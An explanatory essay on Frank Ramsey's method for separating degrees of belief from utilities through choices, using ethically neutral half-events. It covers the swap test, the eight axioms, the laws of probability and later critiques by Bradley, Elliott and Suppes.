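# Separating subjective probability from utility with an ethically neutral event

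## Why can a choice not show by itself what a person believes and what the person wants?

An event is ethically neutral for a person if whether it happens makes no difference to how much the person values any outcome. The word "ethically" has no moral sense here. Frank Ramsey's essay *Truth and Probability* (1926) introduced the idea as part of a method for using a person's choices to measure how strongly the person believes propositions and how much the person wants outcomes. The method belongs to decision theory, the study of choice when the chooser does not know what will happen.

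Every choice under uncertainty depends on both what a person believes and what the person wants. Someone who takes an umbrella on a grey morning may think rain is likely, or may think it rather unlikely but hate getting wet. An onlooker sees the same choice in either case. Anyone who admits only choices as evidence therefore has to do what Richard Bradley, in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (2004), describes as untangling what a person's beliefs and desires each contribute to her choices.

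### The terms

A *degree of belief*, or subjective probability, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes a proposition. How the person would act on that belief determines the number. Someone certain that it will rain tomorrow has a degree of belief of 1 in rain, and someone certain that it won't has 0. *Utility* is a number that measures how much a person wants an outcome, whatever the reason. If a person wants tea more than coffee, tea has the higher utility for that person, whether they want it for its taste or to save money.

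A *gamble* is an option that gives one outcome if a proposition is true and another if it is false, for example "$100 if it rains tomorrow, nothing if it does not". *Indifference* is having no preference between two options. A shopper who does not mind which of two identical apples they get is indifferent between them.

The *expected utility* of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by the degree of belief that it will occur. If $100 has a utility of 10, $0 has a utility of 0, and the degree of belief in rain is 0.3, the gamble on rain has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. Decision theorists usually assume that people prefer the option with the higher expected utility and are indifferent when the two are equal.

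An *interval scale* has an arbitrary zero and unit, but ratios of differences on it are meaningful. Temperature in Celsius is the usual example. Ten, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit, so 20 is twice 10 in Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit don't have that ratio. The step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit, where the steps are 36 and 18 degrees.

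Expected utility makes sense only if utilities are more than a ranking. Early in the twentieth century, a group of economists whom historians call ordinalists, including Vilfredo Pareto, doubted that they could be, because choices among sure things yield only a ranking. In an example from Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a person picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, but so do 100, 0 and −8. The person's choice between coffee and a fair coin toss for tea or milk would help decide between the two sets. On the first set, the thrown coin and the coffee are both worth 2. On the second, the toss is worth 46 and the coffee 0. Uncertain choices can therefore reveal more about utility than certain ones do, but they also depend on what the person believes about the chances, so they don't show utility separately from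 belief.

### One choice and two unknowns

Suppose a person is indifferent between $40 for certain and a gamble that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. Write *p* for the degree of belief in rain and U for utility. Indifference means that the two options have equal expected utility:

U(40) = *p* × U(100) + (1 − *p*) × U(0)

Solving for the belief gives

*p* = [U(40) − U(0)] / [U(100) − U(0)]

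The right-hand side is a ratio of differences, so utility only needs to be measured on an interval scale. Doubling every utility, or adding 7 to each, does not change *p*.

If utility is proportional to money, *p* is 40/100, or 0.40, and the person thinks rain somewhat unlikely. If utility is instead the square root of money, U(40) is about 6.32 and U(100) is 10, so *p* is about 0.63 and the person thinks rain more likely than not. The choice fits both descriptions equally well. As long as the person prefers $100 to $40 and $40 to nothing, the choice fits any degree of belief strictly between 0 and 1, given a suitable utility for $40.

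Collecting more choices of the same sort may not help. Suppose the person always values the gamble on rain at 40 percent of the prize, whether the prize is $10 or $10,000. A degree of belief of 0.40 with utility proportional to money predicts this pattern, but so does a degree of belief of about 0.63 with utility proportional to the square root of money.

We can learn more by also asking what sure sum the person considers as good as $100 if it does *not* rain. The person with proportional utility will name $60, while the person with square-root utility, whose degree of belief in a dry day is about 0.37, will name about $13.50. An answer of $13.50 rules out the description with 0.40 but does not establish 0.63. It shows only that the person would rather bet on rain than against it, and so believes in rain to a degree above one half. Every degree of belief between one half and 1 remains possible,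 each with its own utilities for $13.50 and $40.

### Why not just ask?

Ramsey considered avoiding this problem by asking people how sure they are, but he rejected the idea. He was a philosopher, mathematician and economist who died in January 1930, aged 26. He wrote *Truth and Probability* in 1926, and it was published in a collection of his work in 1931. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019), philosophers and statisticians paid it little attention until after 1954, when Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* made subjective probability a prominent subject.

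Ramsey wanted to show that the laws of probability are a logic for partial belief, as ordinary logic is for full belief, so he needed to say what it means to believe something to the degree of two thirds. He rejected the idea that degree of belief is the strength of a feeling of conviction as plainly false to experience, since "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". He also doubted that feelings come in the right units. The only unit he could think of for a sensation was the smallest difference a person can notice, and he saw no reason why the step from one third to one half should contain as many of these as the equal step from two thirds to five sixths. A degree of belief of one third, however, is clearly connected with a willingness to bet at odds of 2 to 1.

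Ramsey took the degree of a belief to be the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. A belief would lead to action in suitable circumstances, even if those circumstances never arise, just as arsenic is poisonous even if nobody swallows it. He also compared belief to electricity. Physicists found that a wire joining zinc and copper plates in acid deflected a nearby magnetic needle, and they measured the current by the deflection long before they knew what a current was.

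His own example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is probably right and sees someone half a mile off across the fields. The surer the traveller is, the shorter the detour he or she will make to ask the way. Let *p* be the traveller's degree of belief that the road is right, *r* the value of arriving at the right place, *w* the value of arriving at the wrong one, and *f* the disadvantage of the longest detour the traveller would accept. Going on without asking has an expected value of *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*, and asking has a value of *r* − *f*. Setting the two equal gives *p* = 1 − *f*/(*r* − *w*). If *f* is a tenth of *r* − *w*, the traveller's degree of belief is 0.9. But an observer can use the formula only if he or she already knows how much the traveller dislikes walking. If the traveller disliked it twice as much, the same detour would indicate a degree of belief of 0.8.

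Patrick Suppes, who helped turn Ramsey's method into an experiment at Stanford in the 1950s, thinks Ramsey dismissed feelings too quickly. In *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* (2006), he points out that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had published a serious theory for measuring the intensity of sensations in 1921. He also complains that someone who knows beliefs only by their effects leaves the beliefs themselves as an unknown cause. The complaint about Wiener seems fair as history, but it does less damage to Ramsey's argument, because Ramsey also said that even a successful measure of feeling would measure the wrong thing. What matters for probability is how far a belief guides action, and a person could feel vivid conviction that guides very little. Bradley notes that Ramsey let people report how they would act in imagined circumstances, which is surely a kind of introspection.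 Ramsey distrusted only reports of the degree of belief itself.

### What is wrong with a money bet

An old way to measure a person's belief through action is to offer a bet and find the lowest odds the person will accept. Ramsey called this method "fundamentally sound", but thought it too narrow in its application and bound to be inexact.

One reason is that money has diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. On the square-root curve in the rain example, the first $40 adds about 6.3 units of utility and the next $60 only about 3.7. An observer who assumes that every dollar adds the same utility will therefore infer a probability of 0.40 when the person's actual probability is 0.63.

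People also like or dislike betting itself. Imagine someone whose utility is proportional to money, who thinks rain exactly as likely as not, and who would pay $10 to avoid the suspense. The gamble is worth $50 minus $10 to this person, who is therefore indifferent between it and a sure $40. The observer again infers a probability of 0.40, although the person's actual probability is 0.50.

Ramsey saw that small stakes would reduce the distortion from diminishing utility. If people treat a few cents as a tiny change in what they already own, the utility they gain is nearly proportional to the money. This proportionality fails, even for small stakes, if utility is the square root of the winnings alone, as in the example. Small stakes also create another problem, because people cannot be bothered with trifles.

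The last problem is that offering a bet may change the opinion it is meant to measure. A stranger's eagerness to sell bets on rain, for example, may suggest that he has seen a forecast. Ramsey compared this to measuring an electric field by putting a charge into it, which disturbs the charges already there. Critics have since raised the same objection to his own method, in which an imagined experimenter persuades the subject that he has "the power of the Almighty" and can offer whole courses of the world as prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an ordinary measurement to a cold thermometer that slightly cools a hot liquid, but coming to believe in an almighty experimenter is a larger disturbance. Ramsey did not discuss how the problem affects this imagined experiment. It is a real problem if his method is taken as a definition of belief, though a much milder one if an experimenter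 merely offers pocket money on the roll of a die.

### A law for combining belief and desire

Ramsey compared the difficulty with bets to that of separating two forces that act together, which requires a law for how they combine. He took his law from a psychological theory, which he admitted was "now universally discarded", that people act in the way they think most likely to bring about what they want. They may want their own pleasure, somebody else's, or anything at all, so the theory does not commit him to the old utilitarian view that people seek pleasure. He made the theory exact by adding that people weight each good or bad outcome by their degree of belief that it will happen, which is the rule of expected utility.

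Ramsey called the theory a useful approximation, best suited to deliberate and professional conduct. He compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful although it is false.

Schwarz argues that using the expected-utility rule to measure beliefs and utilities is not circular, even though the rule takes them as inputs and they are still unknown. The measurer works backwards, inferring them from choices. Measuring any hidden quantity requires assuming some link between it and something visible, just as reading a thermometer assumes that mercury expands with heat. This seems right as a defence of the measurement, but Bradley observes that it leaves a gap in Ramsey's larger project. Ramsey wanted to show that consistent degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and his proof relies on the expected-utility rule, for which he offered little argument.

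### Taking the probabilities as known

Most economists learned an easier way to measure utility from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), in which people compare sure outcomes with combinations of outcomes at stated probabilities. Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. If they choose a sure cup of coffee over a 50–50 chance of tea or milk, the difference in utility between milk and coffee is larger than the difference between coffee and tea. Varying the probability until the person is indifferent gives the exact proportion. If a sure cup of coffee is exactly as good to them as a 70 percent chance of tea and a 30 percent chance of milk, the utility of coffee is seven tenths of the way from that of milk to that of tea.

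The same procedure would separate belief from utility in the rain example. Before asking about rain, an experimenter would offer the person $100 on the toss of a fair coin. The person would value this gamble at $50 if their utility is proportional to money, or at $25 if it is the square root of money. Questions about gambles with other stated chances would then locate $40 on the utility scale, and the person's indifference between $40 and the gamble on rain would give their degree of belief in rain.

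But this works only if the person believes the stated probabilities. A person whose utility is proportional to money may suspect that the coin is crooked and give it only one chance in four of falling the right way. That person will also value the toss at $25, and an observer who trusts the coin will wrongly attribute the low value to diminishing utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew that many people think of probability as a subjective estimate, but they treated it as long-run frequency because subjective estimates would not serve for building a numerical utility. In a footnote, they allowed that anyone who objected to the frequency interpretation could lay down axioms for probability and preference together.

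Ramsey had in effect sketched how to do that 18 years earlier. He could not start from stated probabilities, because he wanted to explain what a degree of belief of one half is. He needed an event that the person thinks exactly as likely as not, and he had to identify it from the person's preferences alone. The event also had to be ethically neutral, which rules out rain for many people. A farmer in a drought, for example, prefers $100 and a wet field to $100 and a dry one.

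## How does Ramsey's method work, step by step?

Ramsey's method first measures what a person wants, then what the person believes. The experimenter assigns numbers to outcomes by using gambles on an ethically neutral proposition that the person thinks is exactly as likely as not. Those numbers then allow the experimenter to measure the person's belief in other propositions. Suppes contrasts this order with the approach of the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who developed a theory of subjective probability without utility in the 1930s.

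Suppose the experimenter wants to know how strongly someone believes that tomorrow's train will be on time. The person might spend the weekend away, go out to dinner, go to the theatre or stay at home, and nobody has yet measured how much they want any of these. Let *p* stand for a proposition, and write B(*p*) for the person's degree of belief in it. Greek letters stand for outcomes, and Ramsey used the same letter for an outcome and its utility.

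### Step 1: find a proposition the person does not care about

Ramsey's method offers a person a gamble that pays one prize if a proposition is true and a different prize if it is false, then swaps the prizes to see whether the person minds. Someone who doesn't mind presumably thinks the proposition is as likely to be true as false. But this inference can fail if the proposition affects how much the prizes are worth to that person.

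The farmer in a drought might be offered a gamble on rain in which the prizes are a water pump and a radio. The pump is worth 3 units of utility more than the radio if the weather stays dry, but only 1 unit more if it rains. If the farmer's degree of belief in rain is 0.75, getting the pump instead of the radio when it rains adds 0.75 × 1 to expected utility, and getting it when it's dry adds 0.25 × 3. These are equal, so the farmer does not mind which prize is paired with rain, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the farmer thinks rain is as likely as not. The error arises because rain changes how much better the pump is than the radio. Liking rain for its own sake would not cause it, because that would add the same amount to both gambles.

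In general, as Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, explains, the utility of the gamble "α if *p*, β if not" depends on how much the person wants α together with the truth of *p*, and β together with its falsity:

B(*p*) × U(α and *p*) + [1 − B(*p*)] × U(β and not *p*)

Ramsey avoided the complication by starting with ethically neutral propositions, for which U(α and *p*) equals U(α), and U(β and not *p*) equals U(β). He based his definition on Ludwig Wittgenstein's theory that every proposition is a combination of atomic ones, each of which can be true or false whatever the others are. An atomic proposition is ethically neutral for a person if any two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true are equally good to that person. A compound proposition is ethically neutral if all the atomic propositions in it are. Elliott notes the odd consequence that "*p*, and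 either *q* or not *q*" is not neutral by this definition if the person cares about *q*, even though it is true in exactly the same circumstances as *p*.

Few philosophers still hold Wittgenstein's theory, and the method works without it. Elliott and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both use a simpler definition. A proposition *p* is ethically neutral for a person if, for any outcome that leaves *p* open, the person is indifferent between that outcome, the same outcome with *p* true, and the same outcome with *p* false. Bradley adds that the definition has to exclude gambles. Someone who holds a gamble on heads cares whether the coin lands heads, so no proposition could be neutral if gambles were included.

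One reasonable candidate for an ethically neutral proposition is that a coin already thrown and covered with a cup shows heads. To check, the experimenter can ask whether the person would rather have dinner with the coin showing heads or tails, and then ask the same about the theatre and the other outcomes. Some philosophers doubt that any proposition is strictly neutral for anyone, but Ramsey needed only one.

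### Step 2: exchange the prizes

The person must also think heads exactly as likely as tails. The experimenter offers a choice between these gambles:

- the weekend away if the coin shows heads, an evening at home if it shows tails
- an evening at home if the coin shows heads, the weekend away if it shows tails

If the person prefers the weekend to the evening at home but is indifferent between the gambles, their degree of belief in heads is one half. Checking for this indifference is called the *swap test*. An ethically neutral proposition that the person believes to degree one half is called a *neutral half-event*.

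To see why the test works, write α for the weekend, β for the evening at home and *p* for heads. Indifference means that the gambles have equal expected utility:

B(*p*)α + [1 − B(*p*)]β = B(*p*)β + [1 − B(*p*)]α

Moving everything to the left-hand side gives

[2B(*p*) − 1] × (α − β) = 0

One of the two factors must be zero. The person prefers the weekend, so α − β is not zero, and B(*p*) must be 1/2. The test needs that preference, because someone who wanted both outcomes equally would be indifferent whatever they thought about the coin.

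The size of the preference makes no difference, so the experimenter can recognise a belief of one half before assigning a number to any outcome, which lets the method get started. If the person would rather get the weekend on heads than on tails, they think heads more likely, and the experimenter has to look for another coin.

The weekend is paired with heads in one gamble and tails in the other, so its description can't include how the coin landed. But Ramsey had introduced outcomes as whole possible worlds, which settle every question, including that one. He therefore added in a footnote that the outcomes in the swap test must be "so far undefined as to be compatible with both" the truth and the falsity of *p*. Elliott takes him to mean descriptions that are complete except for whether *p* is true.

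Ramsey also assumed that a proposition that passes the test with one pair of outcomes will pass it with every pair. He wrote that an axiom would guarantee this, but Elliott finds no such axiom in Ramsey's list and doubts that the assumption follows from the axioms that are there.

### Step 3: compare differences

A ranking shows that the person prefers the weekend to dinner and the theatre to a walk, but not which preference is stronger. A neutral half-event makes the comparison possible. Ramsey defined the difference in value between α and β as equal to the difference between γ and δ if the person is indifferent between "α if *p*, δ if not" and "β if *p*, γ if not", where *p* is a neutral half-event. Each outcome then has a weight of one half:

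½α + ½δ = ½β + ½γ

Doubling both sides and rearranging gives

α − β = γ − δ

Suppose the person already holds the gamble "dinner if heads, theatre if tails" and can exchange it for "weekend if heads, walk if tails". The exchange replaces dinner with a weekend they like more if the coin lands heads, and the theatre with a walk they like less if it lands tails. The person thinks heads and tails equally likely, so if they don't care whether they make the exchange, the gain in utility on heads must equal the loss on tails.

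### Step 4: build a scale from midpoints

If β and γ are the same outcome, the definition of equal differences puts that outcome halfway between α and δ in value. Repeated halving produces a scale. The experimenter assigns 1 to the weekend away and 0 to the evening at home, though any two numbers would do as long as the better outcome gets the larger one. The experimenter then looks for something the person considers exactly as good as "weekend if heads, home if tails". If that is the theatre, its utility is 0.5. If dinner is exactly as good as "weekend if heads, theatre if tails", its utility is 0.75.

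The same procedure extends the scale beyond its two starting points. If the weekend is halfway between home and a fortnight in Italy, the fortnight has a utility of 2. If home is halfway between the weekend and an evening at the office, the office has a utility of −1.

| Outcome | Utility | What fixes the number |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnight in Italy | 2 | The weekend is as good as "Italy if heads, home if tails" |
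| Weekend away | 1 | The experimenter's choice |
| Dinner | 0.75 | As good as "weekend if heads, theatre if tails" |
| Theatre | 0.5 | As good as "weekend if heads, home if tails" |
| Walk | 0.25 | As good as "theatre if heads, home if tails" |
| Evening at home | 0 | The experimenter's choice |
| Evening at the office | −1 | Home is as good as "weekend if heads, office if tails" |

Ten rounds of halving would divide the interval between home and the weekend into 1,024 equal parts. The experimenter can also approximate the value of an outcome that falls between two marks. If the person prefers a concert to the theatre (0.5) but dinner (0.75) to the concert, the concert lies between 0.5 and 0.75. The experimenter can then ask the person to compare the concert with an outcome at 0.625, and continue until the interval is as narrow as necessary.

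### Step 5: measure belief in anything else

Suppose that α for certain is exactly as good to the person as "β if *p*, γ if not", where β and γ differ in value. Now *p* can be any proposition, not only a neutral half-event. The degree of belief follows from the same formula as in the rain example:

B(*p*) = (α − γ) / (β − γ)

If the person finds dinner for certain exactly as good as "weekend if the train is on time, home if not", their degree of belief that the train will be on time is (0.75 − 0) / (1 − 0), or 0.75. As before, the choice of zero and unit does not affect the answer.

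The method must give the same degree of belief when a different set of outcomes is used. On the scale in the table, a degree of belief of 0.75 implies that the theatre for certain is as good as "weekend if the train is on time, evening at the office if not", since (0.5 + 1) / (1 + 1) is 0.75. If the person considered this gamble only as good as a walk, their degree of belief would come out as (0.25 + 1) / (1 + 1), or 0.625, and the method could not assign them a single degree of belief in the train being on time. Ramsey wrote that we must suppose the ratio to be the same for all outcomes that satisfy the conditions. Elliott (2024) makes this supposition a separate axiom, called independence, in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*.

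The person can now care about the proposition because each prize appears on only one side of the gamble. In the swap test, each prize had to appear on both. Here the weekend comes only with a punctual train, and the evening at home only with a late one. The experimenter can therefore include the train in the description of each outcome, and whatever the person feels about it becomes part of that outcome's utility. Ramsey required this in another footnote, which says that β must include the truth of *p* and γ its falsity.

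Ignoring the footnote leads to wrong answers. Suppose an ordinary evening at home has a utility of 0, but an evening at home after the train has failed to come has a utility of −0.5. For a person whose degree of belief that the train will come is 0.75, the gamble is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−0.5) = 0.625. An experimenter who uses the utility of the ordinary evening will report a degree of belief of 0.625. Using the utility of the disappointing evening gives the correct value, (0.625 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.75.

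Ramsey wrote that his definition covers partial belief but not certainty. Elliott (2017) thinks this is a mistake. A person who is certain of the train finds the gamble exactly as good as the weekend itself, so the formula gives 1. The formula fails only for propositions that could not be false, such as "2 + 2 = 4", because no outcome includes their being false. Elliott simply assigns a degree of belief of 1 to these and 0 to propositions that could not be true.

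### The eight axioms

The procedure works only if the person's preferences are consistent in certain ways. Ramsey set out these conditions in eight axioms, mostly about equal differences in value. He used "value" for a class of equally good outcomes, so two dinners that the person likes equally have the same value.

| Axiom | In words | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person has at least one neutral half-event. | Provides the instrument for all the other measurements |
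| 2 | If two gambles on one neutral half-event are equally good, so are gambles with the same outcomes on any other. If α − β equals γ − δ, the person prefers α to β exactly when they prefer γ to δ, and is indifferent in the one case exactly when they are in the other. | Makes it irrelevant which half-event the experimenter uses, and keeps differences in line with preferences |
| 3 | If option A is as good as B, and B is as good as C, then A is as good as C. | Allows the experimenter to substitute one equally good option for another |
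| 4 | If α − β equals γ − δ, and γ − δ equals ε − ζ, then α − β equals ε − ζ. | Makes equal differences in value behave like equal differences between numbers |
| 5 | For any α, β and γ, exactly one value *x* makes α − *x* equal to β − γ. | Allows the experimenter to copy a difference to any place on the scale |
| 6 | Exactly one value lies halfway between any two outcomes. | Guarantees the midpoints |
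| 7 | Every progression of values has a limit (continuity). | Is probably there to close gaps in the scale |
| 8 | Enough equal steps, however small, will take the scale past any outcome (the axiom of Archimedes). | Rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others |

The second, third and fourth axioms describe how preferences must behave if utilities of the intended kind exist. The first, fifth and sixth instead require the world, or at least the person's imagination, to contain enough things to choose between. If the person prefers anything to anything else, the sixth axiom requires infinitely many outcomes, because there must be a midpoint between any two, another between that midpoint and each end, and so on. The fifth rules out a best outcome. If the weekend is better than home, there must be something as much better than the weekend as the weekend is than home, then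 something better still, and so on.

Ramsey did not spell out the last two axioms. The meaning of the eighth is clear from similar axioms elsewhere, but Elliott calls the seventh something of a mystery. Perhaps Ramsey meant by it that for every gamble there is a sure outcome exactly as good. The belief formula needs something like this, because it can't be applied without such an outcome, α.

Elliott's 2024 book contains a version of the theory for finitely many outcomes and propositions. The outcomes must be spaced so that the experimenter can always find one difference in utility to match another, but if no outcome lies halfway between two others, a gamble can mark the midpoint. The Archimedean axiom is unnecessary because no outcome in a finite collection can be infinitely far from another.

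### From preferences to numbers

Ramsey stated that if a person's preferences satisfy the eight axioms, we can assign real numbers to outcomes so that equal differences in value correspond to equal differences between the numbers. A proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described by numerical utilities and degrees of belief is called a *representation theorem*, and Ramsey only sketched one. Suppes considers the axioms essentially correct, and points out that they only cover how to measure utility. We calculate degrees of belief afterwards, using the formula.

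Bradley reconstructs the missing proof with a theory of measurement that goes back to the German mathematician Otto Hölder. Imagine some marks on a wall, and someone who has no ruler but can tell, for any two pairs of marks, which pair has the greater difference in height. These comparisons are enough to give every mark a number, provided that they meet five conditions:

1. Any two differences are comparable, and the comparisons are transitive: if one difference is at least as great as another, it is also at least as great as anything the other equals or exceeds.
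2. Turning differences upside down reverses their order. If *a* is above *b* by at least as much as *c* is above *d*, then *d* − *c* is at least as great as *b* − *a*.
3. Adjacent differences add up. If *a* − *b* is at least as great as *a′* − *b′*, and *b* − *c* at least as great as *b′* − *c′*, then *a* − *c* is at least as great as *a′* − *c′*.
4. There are enough marks to measure off a smaller difference inside a larger one, starting from either end.
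5. No difference is infinitely greater than another.

The resulting numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so they form an interval scale. Bradley's proof shows that outcomes can take the place of the marks. The difference α − β is at least as great as γ − δ if the person likes "α if *p*, δ if not" at least as much as "β if *p*, γ if not", where *p* is a neutral half-event. Ramsey defined only equality between differences, so Bradley strengthens some of the axioms to cover preference as well as indifference. Any two gambles can be compared, so any two differences can be too. The strengthened fourth axiom makes these comparisons transitive and, together with the second, helps to establish the conditions on reversing and adding differences. The utilities then follow from Hölder's theory.

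Bradley believes that Ramsey would have known Hölder's work. Suppes thinks this unlikely, because Ramsey cited only the physicist Norman Campbell's much simpler account of measurement and seems to have read little on the subject by anyone outside Cambridge. The reconstruction is sound either way, but if Suppes is right, Ramsey found the main idea by himself.

### Conditional belief

Before he could derive the laws of probability, Ramsey needed a measure of how strongly a person believes one proposition *given* another. He described this roughly as the odds at which the person would now bet on *q* if the bet were valid only when *p* is true. To measure it, the experimenter looks for outcomes that make the person indifferent between two gambles:

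- α if *p* is true, β if *p* is false
- γ if *p* and *q* are both true, δ if *p* is true and *q* false, β if *p* is false

Both gambles give β if *p* is false, so they can differ only in what they give if *p* is true. The degree of belief in *q* given *p* is then (α − δ) / (γ − δ).

Suppose the weekend away is a trip to a city, where the person does not mind the weather, and the same train also goes to the seaside. A weekend at the seaside has a utility of 1.25 in sunshine and 0 in rain, the same as staying at home. The person is indifferent between going to the city if the train is on time and going to the seaside if the train is on time, staying at home in either case if it is late. Their degree of belief in sunshine given a punctual train is (1 − 0) / (1.25 − 0), or 0.8.

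Ramsey warned that this is not necessarily how strongly the person would believe *q* after learning *p*, because learning *p* might, for psychological reasons, also change many other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example, in which someone is about to draw a card from a pile with two red kings and one black king. Their degree of belief that the card will be red, given that it is a king, is 2/3. But if they draw a king and look at it, they will see its colour, so their degree of belief in red will be 1 or 0.

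### The laws of probability

Ramsey held that degrees of belief measured in this way lie between 0 and 1 and obey four laws:

1. B(*p*) + B(not *p*) = 1
2. B(*p* given *q*) + B(not *p* given *q*) = 1
3. B(*p* and *q*) = B(*p*) × B(*q* given *p*)
4. B(*p* and *q*) + B(*p* and not *q*) = B(*p*)

The first law follows because "β if *p*, γ if not" and "γ if not *p*, β if *p*" describe the same gamble. Applying the belief formula to the second description gives B(not *p*) = (α − β) / (γ − β), which equals (β − α) / (β − γ). Adding B(*p*), which is (α − γ) / (β − γ), gives 1. The second law follows in the same way from the formula for conditional belief.

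The third, the product law, takes more work. Let *x* be the degree of belief in *p* and *y* the degree of belief in *q* given *p*, and assume that *y* is not zero. Ramsey's proof allows any starting value and any stakes, but it is easier to follow with 0 and 1:

1. By the definition of *x*, an outcome worth *x* for certain is as good as a gamble worth 1 if *p* is true and 0 if it is false.
2. By the definition of *y*, the person can exchange the prize worth 1 for a prize worth 1/*y* if *q* is also true and 0 if *q* is false, and be no better or worse off. The conditional formula confirms this, since (1 − 0) / (1/*y* − 0) is *y*.
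3. After the exchange, the gamble is worth 1/*y* if *p* and *q* are both true, and 0 in every other case. It is still exactly as good as the outcome worth *x* for certain.
4. By the belief formula, the degree of belief in "*p* and *q*" is therefore (*x* − 0) / (1/*y* − 0), which is *xy*.

In the example, *x* is 0.75 and *y* is 0.8. Dinner is as good as a gamble that gives the city if the train is on time and home if it is not. If the train is on time, the city is as good as a gamble that gives the seaside if the sun shines and home if it does not. So dinner is as good as a gamble worth 1.25 if the train is on time and the sun shines, and 0 otherwise. The degree of belief that both will happen is 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6, which equals 0.75 × 0.8. Ramsey dealt separately with the case in which *y* is zero. In that case, adding a prize for "*p* and *q*" makes the gamble no more attractive, so the degree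 of belief in "*p* and *q*" is also zero.

The fourth law follows from the second and third. By the product law, the left-hand side is B(*p*) multiplied by the sum of B(*q* given *p*) and B(not *q* given *p*), which is 1 by the second law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a further law, that if *p* and *q* cannot both be true, then B(*p* or *q*) is B(*p*) + B(*q*). Ramsey did not list it, but it follows from his fourth law, because we can divide "*p* or *q*" into the case where *p* is true and the case where *p* is false and *q* is true.

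Ramsey called these laws of consistency. Someone who broke them would choose differently depending on how an experimenter described the options. Imagine a person who believes to degree 0.75 that the train will be on time and to degree 0.5 that it will be late. Described as a bet on a punctual train, "weekend if on time, home if late" is worth 0.75 to this person, as much as dinner. Described as a bet on a late train, it gives home and the weekend a weight of 0.5 each, so it is worth only as much as the theatre. A trader could give the person the gamble in exchange for dinner under the first description, then take it back in exchange for the theatre under the second. The person would end up with the theatre instead of dinner, whatever the train did. Ramsey mentioned this danger in a sentence, and de Finetti made the argument precise in 1937.

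The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out that Ramsey's definitions already presuppose that B(*p*) is 1 − B(not *p*), and that B(*q* given *p*) is B(*p* and *q*) divided by B(*p*). The expected-utility rule weights the two sides of a gamble by numbers that add up to 1, so the degrees of belief inferred from it unsurprisingly do the same. Several of the axioms also have little to do with consistency. For example, a person who cared a little about every proposition would have no neutral half-event, but would not be inconsistent. Bradley similarly doubts that anyone would accept the fourth axiom as a rule of rational choice without already accepting expected utility. He thinks the axioms are much more convincing as conditions under which choices determine a person's degrees of belief and desire, which seems the better way to read them. Ramsey's derivation shows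 that anyone his method can measure will have beliefs that obey the laws of probability, but not that everyone's beliefs ought to.

### Worlds of every value

Ramsey admitted that he had not worked out the mathematical logic in detail, because he thought that would be like calculating a result to seven decimal places when only two were valid. Most of what he left out is easy to supply, but one assumption in his footnote on the belief formula causes difficulty. He had to assume that, for every proposition *p* and every value, there is a world of that value in which *p* is true and another in which *p* is false.

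The proof of the product law shows why he wanted this. After the exchange of prizes, the gamble must have the same value in every case except the one where *p* and *q* are both true. In the example this happened by luck, because a wet weekend at the seaside was worth exactly as much as an evening at home after a late train. If the wet weekend had been worth 0.3, the experimenter would have needed another outcome that was worth exactly 0 and could occur with a punctual train and rain. The proof is meant to hold for all propositions, so suitable outcomes must always exist.

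Bradley argues that this assumption is inconsistent with Ramsey's own framework. The conflict arises, for example, with a proposition that completely describes a single possible world. The proposition is true only in that world, which has only one value, so there cannot be a better or worse world in which it is also true.

Bradley repairs the method by using ordinary propositions, which leave some matters open, as outcomes instead of complete worlds. He then replaces Ramsey's assumption with a principle he calls Conditionalism, which is that for any propositions *P* and *Q*, there is a proposition *R* for which the person finds "*P* and *R*" exactly as good as *Q*. A late train is bad on average, for example, but a late train that leads to a chance meeting with an old friend might be as good as dinner. However good or bad something usually is, we can imagine circumstances in which it is neither.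 Given this principle, Bradley can prove that the measured degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

Conditionalism avoids the contradiction, but it is a strong claim about what people want. A parent might well deny that any circumstances could make the death of their child as good as a pleasant dinner, and it would be odd to call this parent irrational. The experimenter could still measure the parent's beliefs about trains and weather, because suitable outcomes exist for those. But Bradley's general proof that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability would not hold for a person with such preferences.

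## Do ethically neutral propositions exist, and can the method do without them?

The method cannot start unless the person has a neutral half-event, but Ramsey gave no argument that people have one. Later philosophers have attacked both his definition of neutrality and the assumption that anything satisfies it.

### Worlds that differ in only one proposition

Ramsey's definition compares possible worlds that differ in only one proposition, but worlds never differ in just one ordinary proposition. Take a world in which a coin shows heads and it is raining, and change only the coin, to tails. "The coin shows heads" becomes false, but so does "it is raining and the coin shows heads". More generally, for any proposition *q*, if *p* changes truth value and *q* does not, then "*p* and *q* are both true or both false" also changes truth value.

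Wittgenstein's atomic propositions avoided this problem, because two worlds can differ in just one of them and in the compound propositions that depend on it. But the theory requires atomic propositions to be independent of each other, and such propositions are hard to find. "This point is red" and "this point is blue" are not independent, because the same point in a person's visual field can't be both. Ramsey had raised the problem of colours in a 1923 review of Wittgenstein's book, three years before he relied on the theory in *Truth and Probability*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wittgenstein recognised in 1929 that his position on colours was untenable, and this brought down the whole theory. However, Ramsey had added in a footnote that an equivalent definition could probably be given in terms of another theory.

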